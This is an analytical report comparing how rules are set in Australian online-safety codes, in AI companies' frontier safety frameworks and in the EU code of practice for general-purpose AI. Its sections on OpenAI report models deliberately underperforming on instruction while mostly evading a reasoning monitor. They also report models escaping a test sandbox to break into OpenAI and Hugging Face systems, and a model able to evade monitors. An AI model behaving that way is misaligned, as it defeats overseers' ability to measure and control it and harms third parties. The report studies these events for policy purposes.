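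The code is still voluntary, and DIGI's heaviest sanction is to remove a company from it, which also frees the company from its commitments. DIGI removed X in November 2023, after X left Australians without a way to report misinformation during a referendum campaign.

### A regulator that can refuse

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, must first ask industry associations to draft a code. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, can register the draft only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards", and a registered code binds the companies in that part of the industry. Breaches carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Inman Grant explained in eSafety's *LOG 129 Document Set* (2025) that she has "no power to draft the content of industry codes" or to amend them. If she refuses a code, she can write a binding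 industry standard in its place.

Parliament kept control of the list of harms. "Class 1" material is whatever Australia's film and publication classifiers have refused to classify, or would refuse, which makes it illegal to sell or import. The first codes covered child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, extreme violence, and some other crime and drug content. Industry proposed which services had to look for this material and what they had to do when they found it.

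In April 2022 the Commissioner asked for codes for eight parts of the industry. After reading the drafts, she told the associations in February 2023 that all eight were likely to fail, according to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). The associations strengthened the drafts and resubmitted them. On May 31, 2023 she accepted five, refused two and put off a decision on the one for search engines.

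### Why two drafts failed

One of the refused codes covered most websites and apps, as well as file and photo storage such as Apple's iCloud and Google Drive. The other covered email, messaging, dating services and online games. The main problem with both was how they dealt with known child abuse material, meaning images that a child protection organisation has already verified.

Services can find these images by hash matching. The organisation turns each verified image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash. A storage service computes the hash of every file users upload and checks it against the organisation's list, so nobody has to look at users' photographs. PhotoDNA, a common tool, wrongly flags about one image in 50 billion. A service that scanned 10 billion images a day would wrongly flag about one every five days. Hash matching can't find new abuse images, because nobody has verified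 them yet.

The industry's draft code for websites and storage required only the highest-risk services, such as pornography sites, to detect known abuse images. It did not require this of storage services, though research had found that offenders often use them to share such images. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023), the Commissioner had asked the associations to add the requirement, but they declined "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". She replied that hash matching protects privacy and that some of the main storage companies already used it.

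The draft also let a storage service decide whether it was capable of reviewing material that users reported. If it decided it was not, it did not have to enforce its own rules against that material. The Commissioner worried that companies would judge their capability by their existing systems and never redesign them. A company that could not review files would have had fewer obligations than one that could, and so little reason to develop the ability.

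Some companies also appear to have promised more in public than their associations would put into a binding rule. In eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), a letter about the first messaging draft, the Commissioner noted that the draft fell short of voluntary principles on child abuse that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed since 2020. This looks like a self-serving definition, but it could also be innocent, because a code binds small companies as well as Apple and an association has to write something that all of them can follow. The Commissioner answered that smaller companies could choose among cheaper tools.

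### The refused code and the standard

The Commissioner published draft standards in November 2023, received 51 submissions and finished both standards in June 2024. The table compares the rules on known child abuse material in the refused code for websites and storage with those in eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024).

| | Industry's refused code | Commissioner's standard |
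|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk websites and apps | Must detect it | Must detect and remove it, and prevent users from sharing it |
| File and photo storage | No duty to detect it | Must detect and remove it |
| High-impact generative AI services | No category of their own | Must detect and remove it, which may mean checking what users type or upload |
| Storage services that receive reports from users | Need not enforce their rules if they consider themselves unable to review the material | Must investigate reports and respond to breaches |
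| Reasons for not detecting it | Storage services needed none | Detection is not feasible or practicable, or would weaken encryption; the service must then take "appropriate alternative action" |

The gap was smaller for encrypted messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company can't check its contents against a list. The industry's messaging code had exempted encrypted services from detection altogether. The eSafety Commissioner thought the exemption too broad, and her *Draft Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services) Industry Standard* (2023) required detection wherever it was technically feasible, taking cost into account.

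Privacy groups objected to the draft standards. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, said the drafts had no safeguards for encryption, and the *Joint letter in response to Australian eSafety proposed industry standards* warned that companies would have to undermine their users' security. The final text, eSafety's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), states that no service has to build in a systemic weakness or a new way to decrypt messages.

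The Commissioner's final position on detecting abuse images inside encrypted messages was therefore close to the one she had rejected, except that an encrypted service must now do something else instead. The fact sheet on the draft suggested scanning the parts that are not encrypted, such as usernames and material that users report. The company still decides first what is feasible and which alternative is appropriate, but the Commissioner can challenge its decision.

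Like the tests that gave several banks the same loans, this comparison shows how different parties answered the same question. The regulator wrote a stricter rule than the industry did, especially for storage. Nobody has a reliable count from before and after to show whether less abuse material is circulating. In early 2023, reports of such material to eSafety were up 285% from a year earlier, but more reports can mean more abuse or more people reporting it. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about a year and a half after the standards took effect, the Commissioner still found significant gaps in how Apple, Meta, Google and others detect child abuse and sexual extortion. Those gaps might have been worse without the stricter rules.

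Refusal also gave the services with the weakest drafts an extra year without binding rules, because the five accepted codes took effect in December 2023 and the standards in December 2024. Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to write strict substitute rules before negotiating, but the Australian Act lets the Commissioner make a standard only after the industry has had a chance to write a code.

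### Search engines that write their own answers

The associations submitted their first search code on November 18, 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covered illegal material that a search engine might return, but not material it might generate. In February 2023, Microsoft and Google announced they were bringing AI chatbots to search. The associations' March draft still dealt only with search results, according to Information Age's *New search engine rules to tackle AI and child abuse*.

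The Commissioner called the draft "not fit for purpose" and asked the associations to revise it. She registered the new version in September 2023. It requires search companies to reduce the risk that their AI tools will produce synthetic child abuse or terrorist material. She commended the industry in eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections* and said the speed of generative AI had caught everyone off guard.

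The companies probably left AI out of the code by oversight, at least at first, and nothing suggests that they wanted to exclude it. But if the regulator could not have refused the code, she would have had to accept one that was out of date before it took effect. She got the change in about three months by sending the draft back, while the standards took more than a year.

### Pornography, self-harm and AI companions

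The next nine codes covered material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography, high-impact violence and content about self-harm or eating disorders. The Commissioner registered three in June 2025, including one for search engines, and asked for stronger commitments in the other six. She registered those in September 2025, and the last of them took effect in March 2026. She did not have to write a standard this time, probably because her earlier refusals had convinced the associations that she was willing to.

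The codes require some services to check users' ages and require search engines to show safety messages to people who look up suicide methods. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) explains that the social media code also covers services with AI companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. Companies must keep these chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to harm themselves.

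These codes leave more to the companies than the earlier ones did. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes*, notes that each business must assess the risk that children will reach harmful material on its service, decide which steps are "reasonable" and justify them. A rule can require companies to remove verified abuse images, which are illegal everywhere on a service, but with legal pornography companies have to judge how many children are likely to get past a given age check and what number is acceptable.

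### Objections to the scheme

The scheme covers a very large part of the internet. The legal category that includes file storage also includes most websites and apps, and the companies in it vary widely in size and purpose. The codes and standards therefore sort services into risk tiers, with few or no duties for the lowest. Companies sometimes assess their own tier, which gives them a reason to rate themselves as low-risk.

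Another objection is that Parliament can strike down a standard that the Commissioner writes, but not a code that the industry writes and she registers. Rules about age checks for millions of people can therefore take effect with only her approval. The industry, which often complains about regulatory overreach, drafted those rules itself, though under the threat that she would otherwise write a standard.

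### Enforcement, and a new law

The law gives companies a reason to write an acceptable code. The Commissioner can act at once if a company breaks a standard, but if it breaks a code, she must first direct it to comply.

In September 2025, the eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, had let users make sexual images of children. The company cut off access from Australia in November. Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, changed its terms after she raised concerns, and now requires people who upload models to take steps against their use for child abuse material. In October 2026, the Commissioner warned that some major companies, including gaming services, were not doing enough to protect children, and threatened further penalties (*Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards*, The Queenslander,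 2026). A month later, she called for regulators to have the technical means to examine platforms themselves, arguing that company policies and assurances can't show whether safeguards work (*eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Telecompaper).

On November 25, 2026, Parliament changed its approach by passing the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires platforms to prevent foreseeable harm and write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). A review had found that the existing rules had "delivered important protections" but could no longer cope with the scale of online harm, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. The September draft of the Act would have repealed the industry codes and standards (Mallesons,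 2026, *Digital duty of care*).

The new law moves Australia closer to the European model, in which each platform assesses its own risks. But Parliament still decided much of the list of harms itself, and members disputed what belonged on it. During the debate, the lower house added AI chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. UTS (2026) argued that the September draft was unlikely to cover risks to elections or democracy in practice, because it defined a safe online environment as protection from harmful content and conduct. Australia still relies mainly on DIGI's code for misinformation that poses these risks.

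## AI companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on catastrophic risk. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. No law required either company to publish one, and no regulator could refuse what they wrote, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner could refuse the online industry's rules.

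At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading AI companies promised governments that they would all have safety frameworks. The commitments ask each company to set the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own thresholds.

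The governments suggested no thresholds, and the AI companies chose their own. The companies also decided which harms to cover, how to test for them and whether each model passed. A German bank, by contrast, could lower its estimate of a loan's risk but couldn't change the 8% capital ratio.

### From a test score to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires those safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, top management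 accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's thresholds are written in words, so it needs tests to tell whether a model meets them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes four tests of laboratory knowledge that might help a novice make a known biological weapon. For three, OpenAI set the cutoff at a score higher than those of about 80% of the experts who took the test. For the other, it used the answers that most experts gave.

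| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and test scores don't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. On raw scores, Astra crossed two of the thresholds. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, Astra crossed three, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI chose this stricter count, though nothing required it to. It is also considering retiring two of the tests because recent models score so well that the results are no longer very informative.

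OpenAI has already dropped two of its three tests for the higher level, which assessed whether a model could help design new biological threats. It added three others and found Astra below the threshold on all four. Better tests are a good reason to make such a change, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model would cross the new thresholds as readily as the old ones.

AI testing also has a problem that banks don't have, because the model can affect its own result. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, this shows what the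 model could do but isn't evidence that any of its scores were false.

### Three companies, different thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds of the three leading American developers. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic has revised its policy several times in 2026, and the newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8.

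| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in version 3.0 | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
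| Biology | One threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons | High: gives a novice meaningful help with known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Helps modestly funded groups enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024 | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI development speeds up substantially compared with its past rate |

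In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the wording on cyberattacks in AI companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same danger, so a common rule at that level looks feasible. But OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow. A model that can automate attacks could reach High at OpenAI but not Google DeepMind's threshold, if Google DeepMind thought few criminals would manage to use it. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has anything like OpenAI's Critical level.

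Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy mentioned cyber risks but put off defining a threshold or the safeguards to go with it. Version 3.0 dropped the category without defining either, and none of the changes that Anthropic (2026) logged between then and May restored it. The company still tests its models for hacking ability but hasn't promised that any particular result will lead to any particular safeguard.

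### Converting a threshold into dollars

Anterola and colleagues tried to express such thresholds in a single unit, the extra harm a model would be expected to cause in a year. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals try a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises by $300 million, to $400 million a year.

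Most serious attacks need several steps to succeed, and the probabilities of success at each step multiply. If an attack has four steps and each works 70% of the time, the whole attack works 24% of the time. If a model raises each step to 80%, the whole attack works 41% of the time. An improvement that looks modest on a test of one step can therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

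The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues give ordinary public access a multiplier of 1 and access for vetted users a lower one. If the multiplier were 0.2, the model in the example would add $60 million instead of $300 million. If a company lets anyone download the model, the multiplier can exceed 1, because users can remove the model's safety features.

Anterola and colleagues take their benchmark of $1 billion from the laws of California and New York, which treat damage above that figure as catastrophic. How much a model would have to increase cybercrime to reach the benchmark depends on how much cybercrime there would be without it. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that base, a model adds $1 billion if it increases cybercrime by 0.2%. Victims reported only $16.6 billion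 of losses to the FBI in 2024, and on that base the model would have to increase cybercrime by about 6%. Whoever chooses the base can therefore change the required increase about thirtyfold while keeping the same $1 billion threshold.

The comparison is also flawed because, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, their $500 billion is a total for the year, while California's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident. Ten thousand thefts of $100,000 each would total $1 billion, but none would count as a catastrophe under the law. The $500 billion also includes what companies spend on defending themselves, which the law doesn't count.

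The other inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own illustrative estimates. Their evidence on what models can do comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and success there isn't the same as success against a real company with people watching for attacks. So no one can yet use the method to determine whether a given model has crossed a threshold. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI research, they proposed checking whether progress has departed from its earlier trend rather than estimating harm, which fits the wording of all three companies' thresholds.

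The attempt is still useful because it shows how much companies leave out when they write "severe". Basel supervisors could ask 32 banks to assess the same borrowers and compare the answers, since every bank was estimating the same thing. Nobody can run that test on AI companies while one measures ability, another measures harm and a third has no threshold. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, measured in the same way by every company, that companies could choose to exceed. They argue that without one, a company with a weak threshold puts pressure on the others to match it.

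### How specific the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the French research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could score much higher without inventing new practices.

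The scores depend on how SaferAI chose and weighted its criteria. They also measure only documents, so a company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural because the field is young, whereas aviation had decades of accidents to learn from.

The findings on thresholds are harder to dismiss. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, mostly because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as drastic as halting development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report lists conditions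 for halting development among the elements that frameworks share, though only eight of the twelve policies had them.

### Rules the companies loosened

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have used that freedom to drop something they had promised.

Some of these changes were small. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. In May 2025, it changed a footnote so that a security standard no longer required it to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The exclusion may have been reasonable, since very few companies could stop a skilled employee from stealing data, but the timing suggests that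 Anthropic changed the rule because it wasn't going to meet it.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. This document does list harmful manipulation, including election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach to this harm "exploratory" and defines no risk levels for it, while it defines three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model.

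Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, this meant pausing if the safeguards for the next level of danger weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

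Anthropic's main reason for changing its safety policy was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It calls safety "a collective action problem" and thinks one company can't meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as defending its models against the best state hackers. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it limits the promise to hold back a dangerous model to cases where Anthropic has a significant lead.

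This argument has some merit. A promise to stop is worth little if everyone expects the company to break it, and Anthropic at least removed its promise publicly, before it had to choose whether to keep it. The new version also added some checks. Anthropic now publishes reports that estimate the risk from all its released models, and outside reviewers examine some of them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has had the power to request such a review and the duty to approve the reviewers.

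The promise to pause was the part of the policy most likely to cost Anthropic money. Any competitor could use the same argument for dropping such a promise, and if each company will pause only when the others do, none will. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that when companies measure their risks against each other's, they can all weaken their standards together. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds, which contained no exception for companies that were behind their competitors.

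The timing of Anthropic's policy change also looks awkward. Two weeks earlier, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic can't have rewritten its whole policy in two weeks, so that assessment probably didn't cause the change. More likely, the company had seen for months that its models were approaching levels at which the old promise would start to matter. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company already has that freedom.

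### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into systems at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

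One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased model that OpenAI hasn't named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company wasn't monitoring the unreleased model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools.

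The framework offered little protection here. Only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. It had rated Sol High, which restricts a model's release, but the damage happened during a test. This resembles the MCAS case, where Boeing's low rating of the hazard meant it did not have to add a second sensor. OpenAI underestimated the model's ability and so left out the monitoring that might have shown the estimate was wrong.

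OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had turned some of those safeguards off for the test, as any developer must to find out what a model can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, after the incident became public, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

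### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

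Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also said the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face, but a company with no framework might have done the same after such an embarrassment. The pause in work on Astra is better evidence that the framework affected OpenAI's decisions, because Astra was not involved in the break-in and the framework required safeguards during development once the model might be Critical.

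OpenAI then decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer behind it. Starting from an ordinary account, it also gained full control of a well-defended operating system. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems without defining "many", so OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system weren't enough, but it didn't. A Critical rating advertises how capable a model is, which may have made the decision a little easier.

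OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards made the risk low enough, a judgment that the framework leaves to the company. Some of the evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of approved testers.

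OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch, published in September 2026, warns that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the same ability in its own tests but didn't have time to finish them. The safeguard that OpenAI had added at great expense in August was therefore already somewhat weaker against the model it was built for. The framework sets no numerical limit for this ability.

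OpenAI had meanwhile announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. It had a practical reason, since Critical is the top level and the framework triggers nothing further as models improve beyond it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI wanted structured safety documents before any major training run could continue, and was still working on a framework to codify this. The practices it has announced so far are stricter than the old text. But the company is rewriting its rules just as they have begun to constrain it, and the people rewriting them will also decide whether the new ones are stricter. Who is left to apply the rules is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insists that the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness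 team*).

### METR checks Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its judgments more closely than most companies have. In February 2026, its first risk report under the new policy concluded that the danger from automated AI research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think the evidence supported the conclusion. It thought Anthropic's survey of how much staff gained from using its models was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and METR's own earlier research had found that people judge such gains badly. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

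METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relies heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal tests and the survey itself. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

Even a better staff survey would have been weak evidence of whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold means AI "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities", not doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power, so the company could double its staff's productivity without reaching the threshold. METR has since examined the speed-up itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

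METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but has no power over the company's decisions. European bank supervisors, by contrast, can make a bank hold more capital if they doubt its estimate. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's framework has contained no promise to pause that a different finding by METR could trigger.

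## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, now requires the largest developers to manage the same kinds of danger. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. It doesn't specify how to measure this risk or how much is acceptable.

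Article 56 of the AI Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, chose a group of independent experts to write it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders from industry, universities and civil society contributed. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, and later confirmed that it was adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way.

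Legislators allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready by August 2, 2025, or was inadequate. The experts finished the code about three weeks before that date.

Companies had less control over this text than the Australian platforms had over their misinformation code, which their own trade association wrote. But the experts left the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each company.

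### Where the Act draws its own lines

Other parts of the AI Act leave companies much less room. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, with narrow exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. A company can't avoid the ban by arguing that its face-scraping system is acceptably safe.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's credit. Legislators chose the list, but Article 6 lets a company exempt its own product if it concludes that the product poses no significant risk and documents why. For other listed products, Article 9 requires companies to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but sets no figure. Companies therefore decide much of what counts as acceptable risk, even in this stricter part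 of the Act.

Legislators set one numerical threshold for general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the most capable group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer has to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

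Developers can't easily manipulate this threshold, because their computers record the number of calculations used in training. But it can go out of date. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the calculations, a model that once needed 10²⁵ would need only about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would no longer cover it. The Commission can change the number. The threshold determines only which models the stricter rules cover, not whether a model is safe enough to release.

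### Who decides what under the code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the code's chapter on catastrophic risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. The table sorts the chapter's ten commitments by the four decisions.

| Decision | What the code fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| List | Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation | Whether any other risk counts |
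| Measure | Standards for the quality of tests | Which tests to run and how to express the result |
| Threshold | Measurable levels for each of the four risks, a written justification and a safety margin | Where the levels lie and which are acceptable |
| Finding | The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and must report its reasons | Whether the risk is acceptable |

Besides the four risks, a company has to consider a longer set of examples, including discrimination, threats to privacy and harm to elections. It can leave out any that it concludes aren't systemic. To be systemic, a risk must, among other conditions, be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A company could reason that discrimination fails this condition because much weaker models also discriminate against job applicants. That may be a correct reading of the Act, but it lets a company leave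 out a serious harm because weaker models cause it too.

The standards for testing are the strongest part of the chapter. The code requires testers to match the effort a criminal would make and to adjust the computing power and tools they give the model accordingly. If a criminal could try ten times, a company can't base its result on one attempt. The code suggests that testers need at least 20 working days for most tests. The company also has to send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's answers from each test.

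Companies must also minimise the risk that a model does badly on purpose. OpenAI's trouble catching GPT-6 Astra's deliberate mistakes suggests that they may not be able to. The code asks for "state-of-the-art" methods, so a company could use the best available monitor, miss most of the deliberate mistakes and still comply.

The code defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront beyond that. The industry therefore partly sets its own standard, and when one developer or university invents a better test, every signatory is supposed to catch up. One weakness is that a company can estimate a risk with a word such as "moderate". Two companies that report a moderate risk may mean very different things, so the AI Office can't compare their estimates the way bank supervisors compare two estimates of the same loan.

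### Acceptance criteria

Under Commitment 4, a company sets acceptance criteria in advance for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. For each of the four required risks, the company defines a series of levels based on what a model can do, much like OpenAI's High and Critical. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also explains how it will use the levels and why this keeps the risk acceptable.

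A company whose model reaches the top level, as Astra did at OpenAI, must define a higher level, but the company decides how much higher.

The experts did set a minimum standard in one area, protecting models from theft. Every signatory must plan for attackers at least roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one break-in. It must also plan for insiders. Two months before the code came out, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its own security standards.

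The code sets no similar limit on harm, such as a maximum probability that a model helps someone cause an epidemic. A likely reason is that nobody knew how to measure that probability. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, later led the review that found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI. Companies could easily claim to meet a probability limit that nobody can test.

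The code requires signatories to stop developing, selling or using a model unless they determine that its risks are acceptable. It makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, and Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its own promise to pause, is a signatory. But each company applies the duty using its own criteria, so how strict the duty is depends on the company.

### What changed between the drafts

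The first draft, published in November 2024, had six required risks, two of which were later dropped from the list. Large-scale discrimination is now only an example for companies to consider, and the use of AI to automate AI research appears in the final code as one possible cause of losing control over a model.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the list had shrunk to four risks. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. Their complaint was reasonable, because the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and companies now decide whether discrimination is serious enough to assess. The shorter list does, however, keep the risks most clearly tied to the most capable models.

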